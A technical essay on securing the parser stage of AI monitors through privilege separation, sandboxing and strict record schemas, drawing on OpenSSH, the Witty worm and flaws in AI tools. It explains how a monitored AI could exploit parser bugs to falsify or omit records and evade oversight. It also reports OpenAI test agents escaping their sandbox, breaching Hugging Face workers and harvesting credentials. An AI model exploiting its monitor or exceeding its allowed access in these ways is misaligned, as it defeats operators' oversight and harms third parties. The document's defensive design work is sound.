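# Isolating and Diversifying the Parser Stage of an AI Monitor

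## The ingestion stage and how hostile data can attack it

An AI monitor is software that reads what another AI system produces and judges whether that system has done something unsafe. Its inputs are transcripts, logs, files and tool calls (requests to run a program, such as a web search or a shell command). Some monitors apply fixed rules, and others pass the text to a second language model. Monitors are a central tool of AI control, the branch of AI safety in which designers treat the monitored system as possibly hostile and design safeguards to hold even when it works against them.

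The monitor's ingestion stage turns the monitored system's raw output into structured records. The decision stage scores those records, raises alarms, and holds the credentials and stored evidence. Hostile output therefore reaches the ingestion stage before any rule or model has judged it. The ingestion stage has bugs like any other software, and a serious enough one could let the monitored system stop the monitor from raising alarms.

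Security engineers have four main ways to protect such a stage. Privilege separation splits a program so that the part exposed to hostile input has almost no rights. A sandbox limits what a process can read, write, call or connect to. Operators can also run several separately written parsers on the same bytes and compare the resulting records, or set alerts for crashes and other anomalies. The main alternative is to use a simpler format and a safer parser, which leaves fewer bugs to contain. Defence in depth means combining several protections so that one failure does not defeat them all.

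### A transcript's path through the monitor

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) lists what an agent's message stream typically contains: user messages, tool calls, tool results, intermediate reasoning and the visible output. When an agent copies prices from websites into a spreadsheet, the tool results contain whatever the websites sent, so an outsider can place hostile bytes in the transcript of a well-behaved agent.

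The first code to handle the transcript is a network server. A common protocol for sending it is OTLP, from the OpenTelemetry project, which sets standards for telemetry (the logs and traces that running programs emit). *OTLP Specification 1.11.0* defines two transports, HTTP and gRPC, and requires every server to accept data compressed with gzip, so a decompression library runs next. The sender chooses the compressed data and therefore controls how far it expands.

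Transcripts sent as files go through the same step. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), saves its logs as .eval files, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* shows that these are zip archives.

The next step is decoding. OTLP payloads use Protocol Buffers, a compact binary format with its own decoder. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, an Inspect log by default stores full copies of images in base64, which represents binary data as text. So a monitor that looks at an agent's screenshots has to convert that text back into bytes and then run an image decoder.

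The next step is the parser proper, the code that turns a stream of bytes into a structured object. Docent, a transcript-analysis tool from the research organisation Transluce, provides an example. Transluce's *Inspect* documents a helper function that reads an .eval file and returns a set of AgentRun objects. One parser is seldom enough because the formats nest. A log entry may contain a model's message, the message may contain a tool call in the model's own notation, and the tool call may contain a shell command. The strictest output is a typed record, which has a fixed set of fields, each with a declared type and maximum size.

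A database client or a file writer then stores the record. If it builds a file name or a routing label from the record's contents, the monitored system can influence where its own evidence goes. The record then goes to a set of rules or a monitor model, which scores it, and to a web application, which turns it into a page for a human reviewer. The reviewer's browser parses the text again, this time as HTML. A text field in a valid typed record still holds text that the monitored system chose, so the browser needs as much care as the ingestion stage.

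### Four classes of failure

Fluent Bit, a program that collects logs in cloud systems and often forwards them to a security database, provides an example of each class. It occupies a position similar to a monitor's ingestion stage. SiliconANGLE's *Oligo report uncovers critical Fluent Bit flaws exposing cloud workloads* (2025) attributes the danger to that position, because the collector is the first program to take in unvetted data from containers, files or the network. CERT Coordination Center's *Fluent Bit contains five vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the details. Version 4.2.0 fixes all five.

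The oldest class of attack is code execution through memory corruption, in which input overwrites a program's memory and can give the sender control of the program. For example, the log collector Fluent Bit copied the names of containers (isolated software packages on a shared machine) into a fixed-size space in memory without checking their length. Anyone who could choose a container's name could crash Fluent Bit or run code inside it.

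A logic flaw can also lead to code execution, or to the disclosure of files and secrets, without corrupting memory. The program runs as written, but the input uses a feature in a way the designers did not intend. For example, Fluent Bit derived some output file names from labels that the sender supplied, so a crafted label could make it write files outside the intended directory. *Critical Vulnerabilities in Fluent Bit Expose Cloud Environments to Remote Takeover*, by Oligo, the security company that found the flaw, reports that it allowed full remote code execution in many configurations and had left cloud environments exposed for more than eight years.

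In the third class, the monitor ends up with a false record even though the attacker takes over nothing. Under certain configurations, Fluent Bit accepted data without the authentication it should have enforced, so a stranger could insert forged log entries or flood the alerting system. A record can also be false because something is missing. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory*, the security company's list of flaws it has found in AI software, includes a September 2026 entry about Mistral Vibe. This coding agent checks shell commands before running them without asking the user. When the checker's parser met syntax it could not handle, it could skip part of the command, and the shell then ran the unchecked part. Engineers use the term "parser differential" for an input that two parsers of the same format read differently. Failures of this class are hard to notice because the software can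 keep running normally, as the checker did here.

The last class is a crash or a stall. The overlong container name that could hijack Fluent Bit could also stop it, and a small archive that expands enormously can exhaust a decompressor's memory. The damage depends on how the operator has set up the system to respond. A design that fails closed stops the monitored system when the monitor has a fault, so a hostile system could halt useful work at any time. If the design fails open, the monitored system keeps running without supervision after a crash.

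Text can also mislead a monitor model through its meaning. This risk arises because trusted and untrusted data share one model context, a design Pirch and colleagues found in all four agents they tested. A correct parser passes misleading text through intact, and none of the measures for protecting the ingestion stage stops it.

### What a one-way link stops

Designers can connect a monitored system to its monitor with a one-way link, which carries data to the monitor and nothing back. Hardware that enforces this is called a data diode. A hijacked monitor cannot use the link to send commands to the monitored system, and the monitored system cannot use it to learn which of its actions raised an alarm. Attacks over the link also fail if they rely on replies (log in, read the error message, adjust, try again).

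An exploit, however, travels in the direction the link leaves open. A message that overruns a buffer takes effect when the receiving program copies it, and the sender needs no reply. Hostile code running inside the monitor can then use whatever the monitor holds. It can delete evidence, change scores, or use the monitor's other connections, which the one-way link does not cover.

A flaw in the software library for LangSmith, a service that records the activity of AI applications, shows how an attacker can exploit an outgoing connection. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25528*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, a crafted header on an incoming request could make the library send trace data to a server of the attacker's choosing. The flaw was in software that produces traces, but a monitor that forwards its records could contain the same mistake, and a diode on the monitor's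 input would not prevent the leak.

One-way links also fit poorly with the usual protocols. OTLP is a request-and-response protocol, so a client needs a reply to each request it sends. An operator who wants a true one-way link must either put a relay on the sending side to supply those replies or use a protocol that doesn't need them.

### The Witty worm

A program that only reads data can still be compromised by that data. The clearest evidence is a twenty-two-year-old flaw in the firewalls and intrusion detectors that Internet Security Systems (ISS), an American company, sold under the names RealSecure and BlackICE. These products contained a protocol analysis module, a set of parsers that broke down the traffic of common applications so the product could check it for signs of attack. The parser for ICQ, an instant-messaging service, treated any incoming packet from port 4000 as a message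 from an ICQ server. It copied the packet into a fixed-size buffer, which a crafted packet could overrun.

The security firm eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004. ISS announced it and released corrected versions ten days later, and the worm appeared the next evening, Friday 19 March, at about 8:45 p.m. Pacific time. Shannon and Moore (2004), who worked at CAIDA, reconstructed what followed in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*. CAIDA is an Internet measurement group in San Diego that records all traffic sent to a large block of unused addresses. The block covers about 1/256 of the Internet's address space, so it receives roughly that share of the packets a randomly scanning worm sends.

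The recordings show 110 infected machines within ten seconds and 160 within thirty. Shannon and Moore estimated that the chance of the worm spreading this fast from a single starting point was below 10⁻⁶⁰⁷, and inferred that its author started with a list of vulnerable targets or with machines already under control. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (2005), Kumar, Paxson and Weaver later worked out the internal state of the worm's random-number generator from its packets. They found that the worm first targeted a US military base, and they identified the address from which the author released it.

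After the first minute the worm spread exponentially, and it reached its peak after about 45 minutes. Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, tried to overwrite a random section of a hard disk, and started again. At the peak, the infected machines sent more than 11 million packets a second in total. Twelve hours after the start, half of them had stopped sending packets, and Shannon and Moore think this was mainly because the worm had wrecked them. A monitor wrecked in this way would lose its stored evidence and its ability to raise an alarm.

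The two studies differ slightly on the total number of infected machines. Shannon and Moore estimate 12,000 at most, because machines that change address inflate the count, while Kumar and colleagues give a figure of more than 12,000 in 75 minutes. Kumar and colleagues also showed that a mistake in the worm's use of random numbers left 10% of the address space unscanned, so about a tenth of the vulnerable machines escaped by chance. Shannon and Moore had therefore overestimated the worm's reach when they took the plateau at 45 minutes as a sign that almost every vulnerable machine was infected.

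The worm could infect a machine that only received data, which matters for the one-way link. It fitted into one UDP packet, a kind of message that needs no handshake or acknowledgement. The ISS products ran the ICQ parser on such a packet whether or not any program on the machine was waiting for it. Kumar and colleagues report that some of these products became infected while passively watching a network link, through packets addressed to other computers. A sensor in that position is close to a monitor behind a data diode, which also only receives data.

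Witty's victims had been careful enough to install a firewall, but they would have had to patch within a day to avoid infection. Running uncommon software didn't protect them either. SQL Slammer, an earlier worm, had infected between 75,000 and 100,000 machines, several times as many as Witty could find, and Shannon and Moore concluded that any minimally popular program with a remotely reachable bug can be a target. Popularity matters even less when a monitored system attacks its own monitor, because it has only one machine to reach.

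The attack would be harder now. Windows in 2004 did not yet have address randomisation (ASLR), which places code and data at unpredictable memory addresses that an attacker must guess or learn. Without it, one fixed packet could work on thousands of machines. ASLR makes blind attacks harder, although some exploits still work without any feedback from the target.

### Flaws in tools that inspect AI systems

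The AI field has built its own inspection tools in a few years, and researchers have found flaws of the same general kind in many of them. In the clearest case, HiddenLayer reported in December 2024 that Watchtower, a Bosch AI Shield tool that scans AI models for vulnerabilities, ran code hidden in a malicious model file because it loaded the model to examine it.

Inspect once had a milder version of this problem. UK AISI's release notes list a fix after which recomputing, editing or recovering a log "no longer imports files or builds models it names", so before the fix, the analyst's own tool could import a file named in a log. The same notes list a fix for a flaw of the false-record class, which let agent commands bypass transcript recording.

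Xinference, a server for running open models, extracts tool calls from the text a model writes, as many monitors do. According to the security company Rapid7, versions up to 2.5.0 did this by evaluating that text as Python code, so an attacker who could steer the model's output with a prompt could run commands on the server. Version 2.7.0 fixes this.

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, had a subtler flaw of the same sort. It marks its own saved objects with a special key, but OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) explains that LangChain failed to escape that key in ordinary data. When LangChain reloaded data containing the key, it treated the data as a trusted object, which let an attacker extract secrets. Cyata, the company that found the flaw, points out that a model's output can influence fields that the framework saves and later reloads through features such as streaming logs.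 AI control designers have to worry about this case because the model needs only the ability to write text.

*Traces of RCE* (Silaghi, 2026) describes the most detailed recent case, a flaw in Langfuse, an open-source tool that records and displays the activity of AI applications. The flaw was in the step that expands the flat field names of an incoming trace into nested objects. A crafted trace could change default values shared by every object in the ingestion process, and the change lasted until the process restarted. In the default setup with a single worker process, this could make private traces that other projects sent afterwards readable by anyone. Under further conditions, such as an optional metrics feature or a well-timed race between two jobs, the attacker could run code as the worker's user. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 3.168.0, within a week of its discovery in April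 2026.

Silaghi's attack required a valid project key. That requirement limits who can attack a public service, but a monitored system's software needs such a key to submit traces. It is more reassuring that the flaw lay in field names. In many setups, the surrounding software writes the names and the model writes only the values, so the model could not have triggered the flaw unless the software copied its text into a name.

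Tools for reviewing data have repeatedly had flaws that let hostile content run scripts in the reviewer's browser. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-6578* (2024) describes how Aim, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, displayed terminal logs without neutralising them, so scripts placed in a log ran when a user opened the logs tab. Grafana Labs' *XSS in Grafana Explore stack trace* (2026) describes a similar fault in the trace view of Grafana, a widely used dashboard, where an error report could carry a script into the viewer's browser. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-71446* describes another in the AIL Framework, which analysts use to review material crawled from the web. A crafted web address could run a script when the analyst clicked on a screenshot, and the script could then reach information available to the analyst's session. If the reviewer of an AI monitor can dismiss alarms, a script in that reviewer's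 browser may be able to dismiss them too.

These reports show that the flaws existed and what an attacker could have done with them, but give little evidence of how often anyone has tried. CIRCL's entry for Aim notes only a proof of concept, and Silaghi's demonstrations ran on a test installation. The reports probably also over-represent bugs that are easy to find in web software. Even so, the recent cases differ markedly from Witty, since only Fluent Bit had a memory-corruption flaw. The flaws in Watchtower, Inspect, Xinference, LangChain, Langfuse and the review pages were all logic flaws, most of them in Python or JavaScript, which already manage memory for the programmer.

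## Separating the parser from the part that decides

Privilege separation is based on the assumption that the parser contains an exploitable bug. The parser therefore runs in a separate process from the one that holds the credentials. The operating system keeps each process out of the other's memory, so an attacker who takes over the parser still has to cross a narrow boundary to reach anything valuable. In an AI monitor, that boundary is between the ingestion stage and the decision stage.

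### How the split works

The split depends on a supervisor, a small program that starts and stops the other processes. When a transcript arrives, the supervisor saves the raw bytes without interpreting them and starts a worker. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) explains how to remove such a worker's privileges on a Unix system. The worker makes an empty directory the root of its file system and then switches to a user identity that no other program uses. After that, it cannot open the monitor's files or interfere with the monitor's other processes.

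The worker needs one channel for reading the transcript and another for writing its results. It doesn't need a database password, cloud credentials or the ability to dismiss an alarm, so the supervisor must not pass them on. Environment variables need particular care because they are settings that a process inherits from the program that started it, and operators often keep passwords in them. The worker decompresses, decodes and parses the transcript, writes typed records to its output channel, and exits. If it runs too long or uses too much memory, the supervisor stops it.

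The decision stage then has to treat those records as hostile input, because an attacker who controls the worker can write any bytes to the output channel. Designers can easily leave this step out, since the records come from the monitor's own code. *SoK*, by Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, reviews 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems that divide a program into compartments, and counts validating everything that crosses a boundary among the key problems. Poor validation can produce a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own rights at the request of a program that lacks them. A decision stage would become one if, for example, it deleted a stored transcript because a record contained an instruction to do so.

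### A record schema for a transcript

An attacker can do less with a narrower record format. The table gives one possible schema. The first two fields appear once per transcript and the rest once per event. The limits are illustrative, and a designer would set them based on the system's traffic.

| Field | Type | Maximum size | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript number | Integer | 8 bytes | Supervisor |
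| Time of arrival | Integer (milliseconds) | 8 bytes | Supervisor |
| Event number | Integer that rises by one each time | 4 bytes | Worker |
| Kind | One of seven values: user message, tool call, tool result, reasoning, visible output, image, unparsed | 1 byte | Worker |
| Tool | Number from a fixed list, with zero for an unknown tool | 2 bytes | Worker |
| Text | UTF-8 text | 64 KiB | Worker |
| Continues | True or false | 1 byte | Worker |
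| Image | Width, height and plain pixels | 12 MiB, plus 4 bytes | Worker |
| Source range | Start and length of the event in the transcript | 16 bytes | Worker |

The supervisor sets the transcript number because an attacker who could choose it could file records under another system's name. No field name comes from the input, so the input could not have triggered a flaw like the one in Langfuse's handling of field names. The schema also cannot represent a saved program object of the kind that LangChain reloaded by mistake. Long texts continue in the next event because, if the worker cut them off at 64 KiB, a monitored system could hide a command after a long run of filler.

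The decision stage reads the length of each field before it reserves any memory, and rejects a record that exceeds a limit. It checks that the text is valid UTF-8, that each number is in range, and that the source ranges together cover the whole transcript. Anything the worker could not read must appear as an "unparsed" event. Once the worker has turned an image into plain pixels, the decision stage can check its length with one multiplication. For example, an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes exactly 12,582,912 bytes. The whole transcript also needs a size cap, because 100,000 events with full text fields would take about 6.5 gigabytes.

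None of these checks makes the text itself safe, so the decision stage still needs the usual precautions before it uses a text field in a file name, a database query, a template or a web page.

### OpenSSH as the model case

OpenSSH is a widely used program for logging in to other computers over a network. Its server has to read messages from people who have not yet proved who they are. It also needs superuser rights, meaning full control of the machine, to check passwords and open sessions. A bug in the part that reads messages could therefore let a stranger take control of the machine.

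Mail server developers had already met this problem. *Defensive programming and design, part 2*, McCamant's lecture for a security course at the University of Minnesota, describes how the mail server Sendmail ran as one large program with superuser rights. Its apparently endless bugs in the mid-1990s led to replacements, including Bernstein's qmail, which consists of separate programs, each with its own user identity. Bernstein offered $500, and later $1,000, for a security bug in qmail. According to the lecture notes, he never paid out, although people had proposed a memory-exhaustion attack and an integer overflow.

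Login is harder to divide than mail because the exposed process keeps needing privileged help. In the design by Provos and colleagues, each connection gets a privileged process and an unprivileged worker. (They call the privileged process the "monitor", but it is unrelated to AI monitoring.) The worker handles all network traffic and sends numbered requests to the privileged process, which tracks the login's progress and accepts only the requests allowed at that stage. At the start it accepts two types, and once the keys are agreed it accepts only a request to check a user name. Only the privileged process holds the server's private key, so when the worker needs a signature, it sends the data and gets the signature back.

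Any invalid request makes the privileged process shut down. An attacker who triggers this loses only their own connection, because every connection has its own pair of processes. A monitor can't copy the rule directly, because the monitored system could then shut down the decision stage by causing a bad record. The monitor should instead stop the worker, mark the transcript as unreadable and treat that as grounds for suspicion.

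After the split, 32.3% of the code, or 8,391 lines, still had special privileges, counting the libraries that OpenSSH relied on. About 25% of OpenSSH's own code kept them. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. In their tests, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds after the split and 0.767 before it, a difference smaller than the measurement error.

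They then went through five serious bugs, some of which came to light only after they had written the new code, and concluded that the split would have contained all of them. One was in defensive code, as with the Witty worm, in a function that checked network packets for a particular attack. Another was in zlib, a compression library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. A monitor that unpacks gzip data or zip archives also depends on third-party code. Two of the five bugs involved attackers who had already logged in. The split would not have locked them out, but it would have limited them to the rights of the account they had used.

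Provos and colleagues estimate from the line counts that two thirds of new bugs in OpenSSH will not lead to privilege escalation. They acknowledge that this estimate is rough, and it assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. McCamant notes that the Chromium browser's division into a privileged core and a less trusted rendering engine blocked 70% of past vulnerabilities, though not all new ones. Neither figure accounts for an attacker who looks specifically for flaws in the part that keeps its privileges.

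### The 2024 flaw and the later splits

*regreSSHion*, published by the security company Qualys in July 2024, describes such a flaw in the code that disconnects clients who take too long to log in. When the time ran out, this code interrupted whatever the server was doing and called functions that are unsafe to call during an interruption, including one that writes log entries. With the right timing, an attacker could, without logging in, run code with superuser rights on many Linux systems, because the flaw was in the privileged part, outside any sandbox. The developers had fixed the same bug in 2006, but a rewrite of the logging code in October 2020 accidentally removed the fix.

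OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024), which fixed the flaw, states that the attack had worked on 32-bit Linux with address randomisation. In the laboratory, it took an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections. The developers thought an attack on 64-bit systems was possible, but nobody had demonstrated one. Qualys still called OpenSSH one of the most secure programs in the world and thanked its developers for a design with several layers of defence.

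A monitor's supervisor needs code of the same kind, because it has to stop slow workers and record that it did so. The supervisor should therefore contain as little else as possible. OpenSSH has moved in this direction since 2024. Miller (2024), in *Splitting sshd*, announced a split of the server into one program that listens for connections and another that handles each session, with the eventual goal of moving all privileged code into its own program. Release 9.8 implemented the first step, which made the listening program much smaller because it no longer had to support the SSH protocol. The developers also removed the remaining option to turn off privilege separation.

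OpenSSH 10.0 (2025) moved the login code into a third program. A Unix process normally creates a worker by copying itself, and the copy starts with everything in the original's memory. A separate program starts with its own memory space, so an attacker who takes over the login code cannot learn where the rest of the server keeps its data. For the same reason, a monitor should start its parser from a separate program file, never by copying a process that has already loaded its keys.

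OpenSSH's developers have also continued to tighten the boundary. *Release 10.4* added stricter checks on the data that the server's processes pass to one another, to protect against an attacker who has already taken over one of them. At the suggestion of an Anthropic employee, *release 10.5* (2026) made the server check the type of a client's key before parsing it, so that keys of a forbidden type never reach the parser. A monitor can likewise refuse file types it doesn't need before they reach a decoder.

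The OpenSSH 10.5 release notes also describe a large number of security bug reports, many of them from AI models or people working with AI. In several cases, another researcher later found the same bug independently. The developers infer that attackers who don't disclose their discoveries can probably find these bugs too, and they now publish fixes more often. A capable monitored system might search its monitor's parser for bugs in the same way, and many parsers in AI tools have had far less scrutiny than OpenSSH.

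### What a captured worker can still do

Some splits achieve very little. McCamant gives the example of the Netscape web browser, which could use a separate helper program for DNS, the system that translates names such as a bank's web address into numerical addresses. If a designer stops this helper from reading the user's files, an attacker who exploits a bug in the DNS code can no longer read them. But the attacker can still make the helper return false addresses, place themselves between the user and the bank, and read the user's private web data.

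His contrasting example is a program that converts JPEG images to a plain format for an image viewer. An attacker who takes over a properly confined converter can control only its output, the picture on the screen. The sender of the image could already choose that picture, so the attacker gains nothing. The same is true of parsing mail headers, since the sender writes them anyway. The test is whether controlling the output gives an attacker any power that the sender of the input did not already have.

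Like the image converter, a transcript parser turns one format into a simpler one, and the monitored system wrote much of its input. Unlike the converter's input, a transcript also contains parts the monitored system did not write. When an agent runs a shell command, the surrounding software usually records that the command ran and what it returned. The agent can't change that entry through normal use, but an attacker who controls the parser can omit it or replace the command with a harmless one. The decision stage then receives a correctly formatted but false record.

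The parser of an AI monitor is closer to the DNS helper, because its output is the only evidence the decision stage has of what the monitored system did. Privilege separation protects the credentials, the stored transcripts and the scores of other systems, but a captured worker can still return a false record, which may be enough for a monitored system whose only aim is to hide one action.

A designer can at least confine the damage to one transcript by starting a fresh worker for each. A compromised worker that stays alive could falsify the records of every transcript it handles afterwards, much as a single crafted trace in Langfuse affected the traces that other projects sent later. Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend this kind of division for programs that handle streams of data from parties who distrust each other, and give the example of a web server with many clients. Starting a process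 takes some time, but this matters little if a model takes several seconds to score each transcript.

### Keeping the raw bytes

A second precaution is to keep the original input where the worker cannot reach it. The supervisor writes the raw bytes to storage before the worker starts, and gives the worker only a copy. It also computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Neither step requires the supervisor to parse the content. An attacker who takes control of the worker can still falsify the record, but the bytes that carried the attack remain as evidence.

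Separating the parser can be harder when transcripts arrive over a protocol such as gRPC, because some program has to parse the protocol before it can find where a transcript begins. A relay on the sending side can remove that layer and send each transcript as a length followed by that many bytes. The supervisor then only has to read the length, check it against a limit and copy the bytes.

The decision stage can use the original transcript to run some quick checks. If the transcript arrived as plain text, the words in a record should match the bytes in its source range, so comparing them directly would expose an invented command. This doesn't work if the transcript was compressed, because the worker also produces the text that the record is compared against. A separate worker can decompress the transcript, and the supervisor can store the output, but the check then depends on that output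 being correct. The comparison also misses omissions. An attacker can label the incriminating part as "unparsed", so the decision stage should send any long unparsed stretch to a human.

The stronger use of the raw bytes is to parse them again later. An operator might do this after an alarm, for a random sample of transcripts, or whenever someone fixes a bug in the parser. Reparsing after a fix is especially useful because the operator can run every old transcript through the repaired parser and see which records change. Those transcripts triggered the bug, either by accident or on purpose.

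Re-parsing the stored bytes with the same version of the same parser would usually achieve little, since the same bytes would exploit the same flaw. A differently written parser has a better chance of producing a true record. Re-parsing also happens after the event, so it can reveal that an agent copied its own weights to an outside server but can't stop the copying. The stored bytes remain dangerous, so the investigator who opens them needs a confined worker as much as the monitor did.

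### The breach of Hugging Face's dataset workers

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a large system of this kind, the dataset server at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The server's worker processes read uploaded files so that other users can browse their contents. These workers are in the same position as an ingestion stage, since anyone with an account can choose what they parse.

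The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with its usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped their test environment and looked for material to help them solve the test. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the work. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset.

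The agents used two logic flaws and one memory error in the workers. The first logic flaw involved the HDF5 data format, which allows one file to refer to data stored in another. A crafted dataset could use this feature to make a worker return files from its own machine. The second was a template injection, in which the worker treated part of the dataset's description as instructions and carried them out. This let the agents run code on the worker. The memory error disclosed a limited stretch of the worker's memory. Hugging Face's first account lists the template injection and a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset, but its later timeline lists the template injection and the HDF5 feature. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces long extracts from the later timeline.

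OpenAI found that its agents ran code on 41 of these workers. The workers were separate from the rest of Hugging Face's systems, as privilege separation requires, but they also held valuable rights, which the method is supposed to prevent. Their environment variables contained production credentials, so the HDF5 flaw exposed secrets before the agents had run any commands. From inside a worker, the agents could also obtain temporary credentials for the machine it ran on and tokens for Kubernetes, the software that manages programs across a cluster of machines. Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, an analysis of Hugging Face's timeline, adds that a password with no expiry date gave access to the dataset server's internal database, although Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had written to it.

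These rights let the agents go much further than a parser bug alone would have. They gained root (superuser) access on at least one production machine. One worker's token let them read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's tool for managing cluster access, and with that secret they could list about 54 destinations. They went from running code in a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, its cloud accounts and its internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories.

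The damage to customers was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the hacking test. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. That probably reflects the agents' goal, which was to get data, more than what they could have done. The incident therefore also gives little information about the other danger, a captured worker that returns false results.

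A smaller episode within the attack suggests how narrower rights can limit an attacker. One GPT-5.6 agent used the same template injection on a different worker and obtained that machine's temporary credentials. With them, the agent could read information about the machine and the worker's own container. When it tried to list more of the cluster and read the cluster's stored secrets, the system refused. The agent had exploited the same flaw and gained the same level of access to the worker as in the main attack, but these credentials permitted less.

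OpenAI's test environment kept a signing key where an exposed program could read it. The program, Artifactory, stores and delivers software packages. According to OpenAI, it unpacked Ruby packages without a sandbox and before checking that doing so was safe. Agents that exploited this could run code inside Artifactory, read the key it used to sign administrator tokens, and produce new tokens at will. On 19 July, agents built on another model found the key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenSSH's arrangement is meant to prevent this kind of theft by letting the exposed process request a signature without ever seeing the key.

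In its timeline, Hugging Face blames unsafe processing of datasets, exposed cloud credentials, overly broad access and secrets that stayed valid too long. These weaknesses are common partly because dividing a program properly is still manual work. Lefeuvre and colleagues find that the practice is still far from standard in ordinary software, and that automated tools save effort but sacrifice some security because they take little account of what the data means. A monitor's parser takes in bytes and returns records, so the monitor's designers have the advantage of being able to draw the boundary by hand before the rest of the system depends on it.

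Without credentials, the Hugging Face workers could still have opened connections to the Internet, which the agents used to send them instructions and collect the results through a public dataset. Provos and colleagues had pointed out in 2003 that a process without special rights can still make network connections and gather information about its machine. They recommended a separate mechanism to restrict what such a process may request from the operating system.

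## Sandboxing the parsing process

A sandbox imposes such restrictions from outside the parser, usually through the operating system's kernel. The restrictions therefore hold whatever goes wrong inside the parser, including logic flaws and memory corruption.

### What a parser needs

A parser needs only the transcript's bytes, some memory, some processor time and one output channel. A designer can deny it access to everything else, and most of the sandbox's rules follow from that.

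The supervisor delivers the transcript, so the worker needs no network connection. Blocking network access would by itself have hampered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would probably also have kept them from the machines' temporary credentials, because cloud machines usually get those from a local network address.

The supervisor can also open the transcript and pass it to the worker already open, so the worker doesn't need permission to open files. If the parser at Hugging Face had been denied that permission, it would still have tried to follow the crafted HDF5 reference, but the kernel would have blocked the attempt.

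A parser has no reason to start other programs either, so the sandbox can block it from doing so. Many exploits start a command shell as soon as they gain control, and this rule makes that step fail.

Programs make all these requests through system calls, and Linux has more than 300 of them. Once it has loaded, a parser needs only to read its input, write its output, obtain memory and exit. Linux's strictest built-in mode allows only reading, writing, exiting and returning from a signal handler, so a worker must obtain all its memory before entering it. Permitting fewer calls also protects the kernel, because each call runs kernel code that may have bugs. Programs make many more calls while loading their libraries and settings, so the worker should finish loading and give up its rights before it reads the first byte of the transcript.

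The remaining rules limit memory and time. The compression method behind gzip can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB compressed transcript can expand to 10 GB. If each worker is limited to, say, 512 MB of memory and 30 seconds of processor time, such a transcript stops one worker while the rest of the monitor keeps running. A designer should set the limits well above what normal transcripts need, because the monitor also can't read harmless transcripts that exceed them.

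Ready-made tools can enforce the whole set. Google's *Sandboxing Code* describes Sandbox2, a Linux tool that combines system-call filters, resource limits and namespaces. Namespaces restrict which files, networks and other processes a process can see. The guide gives document parsing as an example of risky code and warns that the hardest part of sandboxing is deciding whether the risk justifies the effort. That decision is easier for an AI monitor, because its designers already assume that the sender may be hostile.

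### System-call filters and isolated libraries

Designers can enforce these rules at several layers, which differ in what an attacker must break to escape. With a system-call filter, the worker still shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who has taken over the parser needs to exploit a bug in the kernel code that handles one of the permitted calls.

Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, measured the overhead of this approach on six libraries that Firefox uses to decode images, video, audio and compressed pages. One version of the browser ran the libraries in separate processes with a system-call filter. Another used software-based fault isolation, in which the compiler adds checks that confine a library to its own region of memory within the same process. Creating a sandbox took about 2 milliseconds with a separate process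 and about 1 millisecond with fault isolation. Separate processes slowed page loading by 13% and increased peak memory use by 18%, while fault isolation slowed loading by 3% and increased peak memory use by 25%.

Much of the delay with separate processes came from passing control back and forth, because an image decoder and a browser call each other constantly. When the processes waited for each other using only the operating system's ordinary method, pages took 167% longer to load. A transcript parser can receive its whole input at once and return a stream of records, so control passes between processes far less often. The nearest comparison in the Firefox tests is zlib, which unpacks a page before the browser displays it. Isolating zlib added less than 1% to page load time with either method.

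Firefox's developers used a framework called RLBox to isolate libraries within the browser's own process. The released version compiles each library to WebAssembly, a program format in which code can access only its own memory and call only the functions its host provides. They first isolated Graphite, which shapes text in certain fonts. WebAssembly increased the running time of Graphite's code by 85%, which Narayan and colleagues attribute largely to immature compilers. By version 95, Firefox also isolated the Hunspell spelling checker and the Ogg media library, according to Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021).

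*TrustMee* (2026) also reports a large slowdown, for a program that checks untrusted evidence about what software a remote machine is running. The WebAssembly version took 3.67 times as long as the native one, mostly because of its cryptographic code. A transcript parser does little cryptography, so it would probably slow down less. Some processors can instead enforce the separation in hardware with memory protection keys, which mark regions of memory as off limits to some of a program's code. *Exploring the Environmental Benefits of In-Process Isolation for Software Resilience* (2023) reports an overhead of 2–4% for a method that uses these keys.

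To escape a WebAssembly sandbox, an attacker needs a mistake in the compiler or runtime that enforces its rules. Crichton (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09*, announced fixes for 12 flaws in Wasmtime, a widely used runtime. Two were critical compiler flaws that could have let code escape the sandbox. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), AI tools now find many classes of vulnerability faster than ever, and the project's developers used them to find a significant set of flaws in three weeks.

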